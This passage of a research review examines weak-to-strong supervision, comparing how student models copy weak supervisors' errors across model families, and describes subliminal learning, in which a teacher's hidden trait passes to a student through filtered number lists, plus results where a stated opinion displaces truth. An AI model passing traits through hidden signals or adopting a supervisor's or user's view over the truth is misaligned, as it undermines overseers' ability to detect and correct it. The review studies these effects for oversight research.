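The second form follows because $M$ is always 0 or 1. Suppose a model fails on 200 of 1,000 questions and 300 labels are wrong. If 60 of the wrong labels fall on the model's 200 failures, both probabilities are 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0. If 160 of them do, $\delta$ is 0.8 − 0.175 = 0.625. *SIMIT* argues that errors unrelated to the input are harmless up to quite high rates, while errors concentrated on the model's own failures reinforce those failures. In the confidently correct set, none of the wrong labels would fall on failures and $\delta$ would be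 −0.375, so labels with a low $\delta$ are not necessarily safe.

### Writing the weak label into the prompt

In the third test, Burns and colleagues made copying the supervisor trivial. They added a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak label as someone's opinion and asked what the model thought, so the student could read its supervisor's answer instead of having to predict it.

| Training method | PGR on the original tasks | PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
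|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Plain fine-tuning produced almost no gain. Most of the benefit of the confidence loss disappeared, but it still helped on several tasks, which is why the uncertainty in its gain is much larger. The drop makes sense because a student that has learned to read the label from the prompt will be confident in the supervisor's answer, and the loss reinforces that confidence.

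The confidence loss is also less well established outside the GPT-4 series. EleutherAI found that it beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The team expected only a small effect at that model size. Removing the 10% of labels that most contradicted a probe on the student's activations gave worse results than ordinary training. This is a problem for any method that relies on the student to identify its supervisor's mistakes.

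A more recent experiment suggests that a stated opinion can mislead a model even when no label rewards it for agreeing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. In one version, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. They then tried to elicit the correct choice from the model with methods that use either no labels or labels from a much easier task. Performance fell most when the model represented the added feature prominently. The character's agreement was the most prominent of the three features they tried, ahead of extra punctuation and a change of tense.

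The same problem appeared with political statements, each labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods picked up political leaning even when prompted about accuracy. Combining several predictors, or mixing the two kinds of method, only partly helped.

These experiments had no weak supervisor, so they don't give a PGR, but they are relevant to the prompt test. Burns and colleagues trained their students to match the opinion in the prompt, so that training could explain the collapse. Canavan and colleagues show that the opinion can displace the truth without such training if the model represents the opinion more prominently.

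### How much agreement is imitation?

In the main experiments of Burns and colleagues, however, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them and trained on the same labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models from limited data. EleutherAI gives a similar explanation in Bayesian terms, in which the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules than for the truth, but the student's prior favours the truth.

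These figures are a flawed measure of imitation, as a reader pointed out in an online discussion of the paper. Two related models will make some of the same mistakes even if both train on true labels, because some questions are hard and the models share quirks. When the supervisor and student are almost the same size, the student would probably have repeated most of the supervisor's mistakes whatever labels it trained on. A larger student makes fewer mistakes of its own, so it agrees with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes even if it copies just as much.

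Comparing the student with the strong ceiling, which is the same model without the weak labels, helps estimate how many of the student's errors come from weak supervision. Suppose the supervisor gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and the student repeats 120 of these errors, an apparent copying rate of 40%. If the ceiling also gets 75 of the 300 wrong, only about 45 of the repeated errors can be attributed to weak supervision. That is 15% of the supervisor's errors, or 20% of the 225 that the ceiling gets right.

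The paper's graphs of agreement omit the ceiling. An invented example shows why this matters. In every case, the supervisor makes 300 errors, and each student makes as many errors as its ceiling does on the questions the supervisor got right.

| Student | Supervisor errors repeated by student | Repeated by ceiling | Difference | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 210 | 200 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 120 | 75 | 45 | 0.70 |
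| Large | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.72 |

The PGR column is calculated from total errors of 290, 195 and 120 for the students and 280, 150 and 50 for the ceilings. As the students get larger, their agreement with the supervisor's mistakes falls from 70% to 33% and PGR rises. Burns and colleagues observed both trends on their language tasks. Yet in this example the number of errors caused by weak supervision grows sevenfold, from 10 to 70, because the larger model could have improved on its supervisor by far more. We therefore can't infer from the published trends whether larger students copy less. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as students grew, which makes the optimistic reading harder to extend beyond the language tasks.

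The figure of 45 is a net difference, so the student might repeat 60 errors that the ceiling avoids and avoid 15 that the ceiling makes. Some of these differences would appear between any two training runs. The figure also combines the effect of copying the supervisor's mistakes with the effect of training on labels that carry less information than true ones. Training another copy of the strong model on labels with 300 random errors per 1,000 could separate the two effects. If that copy missed 85 of the 300 questions the supervisor got wrong, about 10 of the 45 would come from noisier labels and about 35 from the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes.

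The change in accuracy during training is better evidence of copying. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping each run at its best point, judged by true answers, would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, it would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping where the student best matched held-out weak labels. These gains are slightly too high, since the best point in a noisy series is partly luck. Shared pretraining cannot explain the fall by itself, because the student's pretraining is the same at the peak and at the end, so something it learned from the weak labels made it worse.

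The confidence loss reduced this effect. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the advantage of using true answers rather than weak labels to decide when to stop training shrank from 15 points to about 5. The loss also lowered students' agreement with their supervisor, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, students matched the true answers more often than they matched their supervisor.

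### Random errors are not always the mildest

Later experiments have revisited parts of the appendix with newer models. For example, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared two equally accurate sets of labels on Llama models. One set had random errors, and the other came from a search for labels that the model found logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. When the labels were used as worked examples in a prompt, the model's own labels always did substantially better. The paper suggests that they fit the model's understanding of the task more closely.

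This seems to contradict the first test, where random errors did much less harm than errors the student could predict. Two differences may explain this. A prompt probably held far fewer examples than the 13,000 that Burns and colleagues used, so random errors had less chance to average out. The errors also came from different sources. A model that repeats its own mistakes does no worse than it would unaided, while a less capable supervisor adds mistakes that the student would not have made. The result supports the idea that familiar labels help a model work out the task, at least when there are few labels. It does not show that a related but weaker supervisor would help in the same way.

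### From constructed errors to human ones

Burns and colleagues warned against reading too much into the milder patterns. They point out that it is easy to choose errors a student will ignore, but the errors that matter are those people will make. Artificial errors tend to be too easy. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites NoiseBench, a test in which models learn to find names in text from flawed labels. In that test, real errors by experts, crowdworkers, automatic systems and language models were considerably harder for models to cope with than simulated ones.

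*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains why human errors might behave differently. It treats labelling as measurement and traces errors to ambiguous items, individual annotators' tendencies, and changes within one person, such as a lapse of attention. Each source has a rough counterpart in the 2023 tests. A lapse resembles a random flip, a personal tendency resembles the longest-prompt rule, and an ambiguous item may be one on which the strong model is also unsure.

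The mixture experiment suggests that a student's PGR would depend on how many of a person's errors are lapses and how many are consistent misconceptions. Suppose a person gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, 100 through lapses and 200 through misconceptions, and the strong ceiling gets 100 wrong. A student that averages out all the lapses and copies all the misconceptions makes about 200 errors, for a PGR of 0.5. If only 20 of the person's 300 errors were lapses, the student would make about 280 errors and PGR would be 0.1. The person is equally accurate in both cases, and experiments with constructed errors cannot show which case is more typical.

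Researchers could get closer by building label sets from real disagreements between annotators. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this to test detectors of false statements by language models. One of its methods uses every label where a chosen annotator disagreed with the final label, which preserves that person's consistent mistakes. Another draws disagreeing labels at random from all annotators, to imitate poor quality control. The paper compares both with random flips, keeping 15% of labels wrong in each case. The same sets could be added to the six in the second test. However, an annotator who disagrees with the final label is not always mistaken, so the approach works best on questions whose answers can be checked independently.

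Burns and colleagues also suggested having third-grade children label the data for a strong model, which would test the concern behind their prompt experiment more directly. A student supervised by people will not usually find their answers in its prompt, but it may have read enough human writing to predict them. The more accurate those predictions are, particularly on questions people get wrong, the closer PGR would fall to the 0.002 of the prompt test.

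## Weak-to-strong results when the models come from different families

A more direct way to test the effect of shared pretraining is to give the student a supervisor from another model family. Weak-to-strong papers have included such pairs since 2023, mostly to show that a method works beyond one series of models. Few also include same-family pairs trained the same way, which means much of the evidence on the effect of model family comes from data collected for another purpose.

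### AlexNet and DINO

The earliest pair from different families is in the 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. For students, they used linear probes on two frozen DINO networks, which had learned from unlabeled photographs. They trained the probes on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs and tested them on another 10,000.

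| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

ViT-B/8 gained more points over AlexNet than ResNet-50 did (7.6 against 4.1), and its PGR is lower only because its ceiling is much higher. ResNet-50's higher PGR therefore doesn't show a benefit of similar architecture, even though ResNet-50 is a convolutional network like AlexNet and ViT-B/8 is a Transformer.

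AlexNet and DINO differ in developer, training method and age, but AlexNet and the standard DINO networks learned from the same ImageNet training photographs, AlexNet with the labels and DINO without them. The experiment also had no same-family pair, such as a small DINO network supervising a large one. It shows that a student can improve on a supervisor from another family, but not whether it would improve more or less with a supervisor from its own family.

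A later run of the same pair, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), gave a PGR of about 61%, compared with 41.5% in 2023. The AlexNet supervisor had 54.9% accuracy, the ViT-B/8 student reached 66.8%, and the ceiling was 74.5%. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues split the photographs differently and searched for the best learning rate and length of training. If such details can change the PGR of a single pair by 20 points, a mixed pair from one paper and a same-family pair from another are not worth comparing.

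Jeon and colleagues then had AlexNet label kinds of images it had not trained on, such as tissue slides from another hospital or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Average PGR fell to 1.8%. On satellite images from a different period, the student was slightly less accurate than AlexNet. The models' origins had not changed, so a supervisor's familiarity with the inputs can matter far more than its relation to the student.

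They also tried a mixed pair of language models, with Qwen2.5-0.5B supervising the medical model Meditron-7B on exam questions. The supervisor got 25.7% right, the student 26.0% and the ceiling 27.6%. The 1.9-point gap between supervisor and ceiling is too small for a meaningful PGR. They tested their same-family language pairs on product reviews instead, so the language results can't be used to compare same-family and mixed pairs either.

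### Twelve pairs on fifteen tasks

Goel and colleagues collected much better data on language models. They used four supervisors: Google's Gemma 2 2B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Microsoft's Phi-2. The students were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They paired every supervisor with every student, which makes three same-family pairs and nine mixed ones. They ran each pair on 15 of the yes-or-no language tasks from 2023, for 180 training runs in total.

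"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" followed the usual three-model procedure with the confidence loss, splitting 10,000 training examples per task in half. It measured the student's similarity to the supervisor on 1,000 separate questions with CAPA, its chance-corrected measure of error overlap. This was before the student saw any weak labels, when it was still the pretrained model with a simple yes-or-no output layer.

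Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, which corresponds to 72% of the variation in gain. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the untrained student, the correlation was −0.35, which corresponds to 12% of the variation that the accuracy difference doesn't explain.

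The drop is large because gain is measured from the student's own starting accuracy, whereas PGR is measured from the supervisor's. On average, the student started at 75.1%, the supervisor was at 79.2%, the trained student reached 82.5% and the ceiling was 86.3%. More than half of the student's 7.4-point gain therefore brought it up to the supervisor's level. A student that starts close to guessing must gain a lot to reach that level, and its errors will also have little in common with any other model's. Low similarity and high gain would then go together even if the supervisor's particular errors made no difference.

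The result is also hard to interpret as evidence about families. Goel and colleagues note that similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task. The correlation therefore reflects differences between tasks more than differences between supervisors, and the 180 runs are far from independent. The reported p-value is below 0.01, but if the 15 tasks were the only independent observations, a correlation of −0.35 would have a p-value of about 0.2.

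Another limitation is the choice of supervisors. Goel and colleagues dropped three other weak models because they were less accurate than the untrained student on some tasks and made it worse. The published correlation therefore describes supervisors that had something to teach the student from the start, which may not be true of people supervising a much more capable system.

### Questions that only one model gets right

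Goel and colleagues also asked where the students' correct answers came from. They divided the test questions into four groups by whether the supervisor and the strong ceiling each answered correctly, then measured the trained student's accuracy in each group. The counts below follow from the average accuracies.

| Who is right | Questions per 1,000 | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and ceiling | 763 | 97.2% |
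| Only the ceiling | 100 | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 29 | 42.2% |
| Neither | 108 | 12.2% |

The supervisor can't have supplied the answer to questions that only the ceiling model, the strong model trained on true labels, gets right. Goel and colleagues therefore attribute the 71.9% to elicitation, meaning that the weak labels bring out something the student already knew. They attribute the 42.2% to knowledge that the supervisor passed on, because the strong model gets those questions wrong even when trained on true labels.

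On this view, the usual ceiling is too low. A student that answered correctly whenever at least one of the two models did would score 89.2%, compared with 86.3% for the usual ceiling. With 89.2% as the ceiling, the average student recovered 33% of the gap instead of 46%. But to reach 89.2%, a student would have to pick the correct answer every time only one of the two models was right.

The 42.2% probably overstates how much the supervisor passed on. Goel and colleagues found that about 10% of predictions changed when they retrained models on true labels from the other half of the data. In a yes-or-no task, each change either corrects an error or creates one, so if accuracy stays the same, half the changes are corrections. A second strong ceiling that had never seen a weak label might therefore correct about 50 of the first one's 137 errors per 1,000 questions, or over a third, and presumably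 a larger share on the questions that a smaller model can answer.

The same calculation applies to the higher ceiling. Two ceilings trained on different halves would together answer about 913 questions per 1,000, more than the 892 that the ceiling and the supervisor answer together. To measure how much the supervisor adds, researchers would have to compare it with a second ceiling.

On the training examples, students were right on 59% of the questions that only the supervisor got right, and on 56% of those that only the ceiling got right. They therefore repeated 44% of the supervisor's avoidable errors on these examples, but only 28% on new questions. They had partly memorized the weak labels without fully adopting the rules behind them, which resembles the benign overfitting in the theory of Xue and colleagues.

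### Do students copy relatives more?

The appendix gives these figures for each pair, so readers can compare same-family and mixed pairs, which Goel and colleagues did not do. The table shows how often each student repeated its supervisor's error on questions that the ceiling model answered correctly.

| Supervisor | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.0% (same family) | 25.0% | 27.7% |
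| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.6% | 26.7% (same family) | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.0% | 22.8% | 26.6% (same family) |
| Phi-2 | 32.1% | 28.9% | 31.0% |

A fair comparison has to exclude Phi-2, because none of the students come from its family. In the remaining nine pairs, each supervisor and each student appears once with a model from its own family and twice with models from other families, so differences in how good the individual models are should mostly cancel. Students repeated 27.4% of their supervisor's errors when the two came from the same family and 27.2% when they came from different families. On questions that only the supervisor got right, students were correct 41.3% of the time with a supervisor from the same family and 40.7% with one from a different family.

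This is some of the most direct evidence on whether students copy more errors from supervisors in their own family, and it shows almost no effect. Meta made the Llama supervisor, Llama 3.2 3B, by cutting down the student, Llama 3.1 8B, and training the result partly on the outputs of larger Llama models, so the two are about as closely related as models of different sizes can be. Yet the student repeated slightly fewer errors from this supervisor than from the Gemma and Qwen ones.

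The choice of student affected how often errors were repeated more than model family did. With Phi-2 excluded as a supervisor, the Gemma student repeated about 30% of its supervisors' avoidable errors and the Qwen student about 25%. Every student repeated a larger share of Phi-2's errors than of any other supervisor's, even though Phi-2 was related to none of them. Students trained on Phi-2's labels were also right most often on questions that only Phi-2 could answer, so they seem to have followed their supervisor more closely in general. More confident or more consistent labels could explain this.

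There are only three same-family pairs, and the confidence loss may have suppressed a difference that plain fine-tuning would show. The percentages also leave out how many questions fall into each group for each pair. If related models fail on more of the same questions, a student with a related supervisor could correct fewer of its supervisor's errors. Family could therefore change the total gain even when the rate of copying stays the same.

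### Similarity before training and misfit after it

Similarity and misfit both measure disagreement between supervisor and student, but at different times. Goel and colleagues measured similarity before weak-to-strong training, so in principle it could help someone choose a supervisor. The misfit in Charikar and colleagues' theorem is the disagreement that remains after training. Misfit has the advantage of not needing true answers, whereas CAPA, the similarity measure, needs some because its correction for chance depends on the two models' accuracy.

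The two measures can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time, and a student starts at 70% with very different errors. If the student learns to copy the supervisor perfectly, it gains 10 points by the definition of Goel and colleagues, as the low initial similarity between the two models would suggest. But its misfit and its gain over the supervisor are both zero. A student that ended at 84% would have gained 14 points over its starting accuracy and 4 over the supervisor.

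A student with low similarity to its supervisor may still copy the supervisor's errors, because in Li and Cai's linear theory copying depends on what the student can learn to express. Goel and colleagues describe the link between similarity and lower gain as a correlation. To show causation, they write, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

### Written replies from Llama and Qwen supervisors

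*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tested mixed pairs on a different kind of task, in which the supervisor writes replies to users' requests and the student learns from those replies. The method needs two versions of the supervisor, from before and after a round of preference training. It then favours words that this training made more likely. For a possible next word $y$, the score is

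$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y)} + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that each version gives to the word, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose preference training raised one word's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and left another's at 0.4. Ordinary decoding would favour the second word. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are −0.05 and −0.46, so the method picks the first.

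The student trains on the resulting replies, and then on pairs that rank the supervisor's reply above the student's own. Each score below is the average of four win rates against replies from GPT-4 models, also judged by a GPT-4 model.

| Student | Before training | Qwen2.5 3B supervisor | Llama 3.2 3B supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.2 | 52.7 (same family) | 51.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.5 | 42.8 | 41.6 (same family) |

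The paper describes mixed pairs as scoring about 1.0 to 1.5 points lower than same-family pairs, but its results support this only for the Qwen student. The Llama student scored 1.2 points higher with the Qwen supervisor than with the Llama supervisor. Same-family pairs average 47.15 and mixed pairs 47.25, so there is no sign of a family effect.

A simpler explanation is that Qwen was the better supervisor for both students. After preference training, the Qwen supervisor's own average was about 38 and the Llama supervisor's about 31. Even this is uncertain, because most of the individual win rates have a margin of error of one to three points.

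The mixed pairs were also less separate than they appear, because both supervisors learned their preferences from the rankings of a single reward model built on Llama 3 8B. When the Qwen supervisor taught Llama 3 8B, it may have passed on some of what it learned from a model closely related to the student.

### Mistakes, reasoning and word probabilities

Family seems to matter more in a method that uses a weak model's mistakes as warnings. *CritICL* (2026) collects examples of small models' failures and puts them in a large model's prompt, with no further training. It used failures of small Llama models to help Qwen2.5-72B, and failures of small Qwen models to help Llama-3.1-70B. Both large models did better with these failures than with ordinary worked examples, but the improvement was substantially larger when the failures came from their own family. Models in the same family also failed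 in considerably more similar ways than models from different families.

Shared errors can make warnings more useful and still hurt weak-to-strong training. A warning is most useful to a model that is likely to make the mistake, whereas a wrong training label teaches the model to make it.

In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model and a stronger one take turns reasoning about a problem. They trained the weaker model, Inkling-Small, alongside a copy of itself, then paired it with stronger models that they left unchanged. On 96 visual puzzles, accuracy rose by 11.5 points for Kimi K2.6, and by 17.7 and 5.2 points for Nemotron 3 Ultra at two levels of reasoning effort. With the larger Inkling model, which is from the same family as Inkling-Small, the best accuracy rose from 78.1% to 81.6%.

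The larger gains in mixed pairs may have little to do with family. The models also differed in starting accuracy and in how long they could reason. In the mixed pairs, the procedure stopped the reasoning and prompted the model for an answer, while a model working alone had to finish by itself, and this help could account for some of the gain. Still, the result shows that a weaker model can be useful to a stronger one from another family when the two communicate in ordinary text.

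Distillation, in which a student learns from a more capable teacher, offers some indirect evidence. In *CompassOPD*, Gu, Si and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by having a teacher score each piece of text the student wrote. A Qwen3 teacher kept improving the student, while a Qwen3.5 teacher of similar ability stopped helping early on. In another comparison, two Qwen3.5 teachers differed by 16.7 points in accuracy, but their students differed by only 0.1 points.

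Gu and colleagues traced the problem to habits that the teacher's whole family has in common. The training signal for a piece of text is the log-probability that the teacher $T$ gives it, minus the one that the student $S$ gives it. With a small model $R$ from the teacher's family as a reference, the signal splits into two parts:

$$\log T - \log S = (\log R - \log S) + (\log T - \log R)$$

The teacher's log-probability for a text minus the student's can be split into two parts. The first is the small reference model's log-probability minus the student's, which reflects how the families differ. The second is the teacher's minus the reference's, which reflects what changes as the teacher's family gets more capable. Suppose the log-probabilities are −1 for the student, −3 for the reference and −2.5 for the teacher. The second part is +0.5, because the teacher gives the text a higher probability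 than its smaller relative does. But the first part is −2, so the total is −1.5 and the student is pushed away from the text. In the experiments, the smallest Qwen3.5 model pushed the student in the same direction as the largest on 70% of the text. Removing the family difference raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 5.5 points across three students.

This evidence has limited relevance to weak-to-strong training, because a distilled student is supposed to copy its teacher. The comparison of related and unrelated teachers also used only two generations of models from one company, although two of the three students in the later tests came from other developers. Still, the study shows that a difference in origin between teacher and student can outweigh the useful part of a training signal made up of word-by-word probabilities.

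### Why the results seem to disagree

The experiments pass different things from one model to the other, and they measure success in different ways.

| Experiment | What the weaker model provides | Same-family pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, without Phi-2 | Yes-or-no labels | 27.4% of avoidable errors repeated | 27.2% |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Written replies | Average score of 47.15 | 47.25 |
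| *CritICL* | Examples of mistakes | Larger improvement | Smaller improvement |
| Liang and colleagues | Steps of reasoning | 3.5 points | 5.2 to 17.7 points |

A yes-or-no label shows almost nothing about how a model writes, so family can affect it only through which questions the supervisor gets wrong and how confident it is. Word-by-word probabilities reflect much more of a family's style. The contrastive method may avoid the effect of that style because it compares two versions of one supervisor, much as Gu and colleagues compare two members of one family. But this can't fully explain why family mattered so little, because plain fine-tuning on the supervisors' replies makes no such comparison and its scores also barely depended on family. The Qwen student scored 23.4 with both supervisors, and the Llama student scored 14.1 with one and 14.4 with the other. Plain fine-tuning also left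 both students worse than they started.

Switching to a supervisor from a different family usually changes the supervisor's accuracy too, which can distort performance gap recovered (PGR). Suppose a student has a ceiling of 86% accuracy and reaches 83% with either of two supervisors. If the same-family supervisor is 80% accurate and the different-family supervisor is 76% accurate, PGR is 0.5 with the first and 0.7 with the second, even though the student is equally accurate in both cases.

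The tokenizer matters most when one model learns from another's probabilities, since the two may split the same sentence into different tokens. Gu and colleagues had to align these tokens before they could compare a teacher with a student. Yes-or-no labels don't require this alignment, but the tokenizer could still affect which questions a model gets wrong, for example in spelling or arithmetic.

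Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, is also a confounder. It can make two companies' models more alike than their pretraining did. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, for example, both supervisors' post-training used the same reward model. Two models from the same company can also have very different post-training.

The label "same family" can be misleading because it can cover models from different generations. Xue and colleagues used 28 supervisors for Qwen-7B, and the only Qwen model among them was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is from a later generation than the student.

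### What a matched comparison must hold fixed

The simplest sound design takes at least two families, with a supervisor and a student from each, and trains every combination. If $g_{ij}$ is the accuracy of student $j$ after learning from supervisor $i$, the effect of belonging to the same family is

$$\frac{(g_{11}+g_{22})-(g_{12}+g_{21})}{2}$$

A supervisor that is better for every student raises one same-family result and one mixed-family result by the same amount, so its advantage cancels out. A more capable student's advantage cancels out in the same way. The formula gives −0.1 for the four scores in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*. The formula works for accuracy but not for performance gap recovered (PGR), because PGR divides each result by a different gap.

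Cancelling is still only approximate, because a student may respond differently to a good supervisor than to a poor one. A stricter test would therefore also fix the following:

- the supervisors' accuracy on the questions they label, and how confident their labels are;
- the size of each supervisor, and whether it has had post-training;
- the student, its ceiling, and the number of labels it sees;
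- the loss, the learning rate and the rule for when to stop training.

Researchers could match the supervisors' accuracy by stopping the better one's fine-tuning early, but this might make its labels less confident, so they would need to check both accuracy and confidence. They should also measure how much the supervisor's and student's errors overlap before training the student, because a pair from different families often shares nearly as many errors as a pair from the same family.

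Repeated runs are necessary too. If two runs of the same set-up disagree on 10% of 5,000 test questions, as the retraining by Goel and colleagues suggests, the difference in their accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.45 points from chance alone. A one-point advantage on a single task is therefore weak evidence, and detecting an effect of a few tenths of a point would take many tasks. Families also differ in corpus, data order, architecture, tokenizer and training recipe at once, so even a clear effect of family would not show which of these differences caused it.

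## Experiments that vary initialization, data and architecture

Researchers need models that differ in only one respect at a time to find out which differences between model families matter. The most systematic experiments of this kind study subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from training data unrelated to the trait. As in weak-to-strong training, one model learns from another's outputs and may absorb something nobody meant to pass on.

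### A preference that passes through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their main experiment, they used a hidden instruction to tell a teacher model that it loved owls. The teacher then continued short lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded any reply containing anything but numbers. The student, which was the same model without the instruction, named owls as its favourite animal more often after training on these lists. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud, Le and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

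Training a student on lists of numbers generated by a teacher largely failed to transfer the teacher's traits when the two had different base models. If the lists contained a hidden meaning that any model could learn, these students should have picked up the traits too. The failures suggest that the lists contain patterns that only affect students with the teacher's base model.

### Why a common starting point should matter

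Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and learning the trait moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. The student then trains to match some output $h$ that has nothing to do with the trait. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of $h$ with respect to the weights. One gradient step on the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

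$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever inputs it trains on. If $\Delta$ was a small step that lowered the teacher's loss on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

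A model with two weights shows how the starting point affects what the student learns. The teacher starts at (0, 0), and training moves it to (1, 0). The student is then trained to match the teacher on an unrelated output, the sum of the two weights, which is 1 for the teacher. A student that also starts at (0, 0) has an output of 0, so matching the teacher raises both of its weights, including the one that the teacher's training raised. A student that starts at (3, 0) has an output of 3, so matching the teacher lowers both weights, even though the teacher's training raised the first. This happens because the starting points differ by 3, while training moved the teacher by only 1.

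*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of shared initialization on a small image classifier with extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits through its ordinary outputs. The student learned to match the teacher's extra outputs and saw only random noise. It then classified 75% of digits correctly if it had started from the teacher's initial weights, but only 9.5% if it had not, which is about the 10% expected from guessing. Freezing the layers that feed both sets of outputs also reduced accuracy to chance, so the transfer must have depended on training those layers.

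For a language model, "the same initial weights" can mean either the random weights at the start of pretraining or the pretrained weights at the start of fine-tuning. The teacher learns its trait during fine-tuning, so the algebraic guarantee applies to a teacher and student fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. It does not apply to two models that start pretraining from the same random weights but are trained on the text in different orders, because their weights already differ when fine-tuning starts.

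### One part of the lineage at a time

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated several of the parts that make up a pretraining lineage. They mainly used Pythia models with 160 million parameters and OLMo models with about a billion, none of which had chat training. Their main procedure has three steps:

1. They fine-tune a teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one chosen animal.
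2. The teacher extends lists of random three-digit numbers, and they keep 10,000 of its continuations that contain only numbers.
3. The student trains on these lists. A control student trains with the same settings on lists from the teacher's base model, which has not learned the preference.

The effect is the average probability the student gives to the animal over 50 new sentences, minus the control student's average. For most pairs of base models, the experiments used ten trained versions of the teacher and at least 30 combinations of training settings for the student.

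The PolyPythias suite includes three models that supposedly differ from Pythia-160M only in their initial weights. Tang and colleagues compared the earliest saved versions and found that all three had started from the same initial weights as Pythia-160M. Anyone who used these models to study initialization was therefore comparing nearly identical training setups. To fix this, Tang and colleagues trained two new models with different initial weights and the original data order.

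Many combinations of settings produced no transfer, so an average over every run could hide an effect that appears only under some settings. Tang and colleagues therefore counted what they call exceedances, which are students that give the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same animal and pair of base models. For example, if the highest control for one pair gives "dog" a probability of 4%, a student that gives it 7% is an exceedance. The effect is the difference between a student and its own control, so if that control gives 2%, the effect is 5 percentage points. The medians below cover only exceedances, so they describe how large the effect was where it clearly occurred.

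| What teacher and student share | Exceedances, share of runs | Median effect among exceedances (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights, but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: corpus, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
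| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M (different sizes) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row in the table has far more exceedances than chance would produce. For example, with a shared data order but different initial weights, there were 957 exceedances in 6,000 runs, while random relabelling of students and controls gave more than 264 only 5% of the time. No single shared property in the table was necessary for transfer, but using the same pretrained model for both roles produced by far the largest effects in both families.

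### Initial weights, data order and an attempted copy

Among Pythia pairs with different initial weights, Tang and colleagues compared all matched runs and found no significant difference in average effect between pairs that shared a data order and pairs that did not. The median in the Pythia rows is higher with a shared order (1.9 points, compared with 0.8 without), largely because the mix of animals differs. The preference for dogs usually produced the largest effects, and it accounts for 52% of the exceedances among pairs that share only data order, compared with 19% among pairs that share neither. For dogs alone, the median is lower with a shared order (3.3 points, compared with 5.6 without).

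Pythia provides stronger evidence that sharing initial weights increases transfer. Across all matched runs for dogs, including those without transfer, pairs that shared only initial weights had an average effect 6.8 points higher than pairs that shared neither initial weights nor data order. Across all four animals, the difference was 2.2 points. For dogs, pairs that used the same model had an average effect 38 points higher than pairs that shared only initial weights, so both differences are small by comparison.

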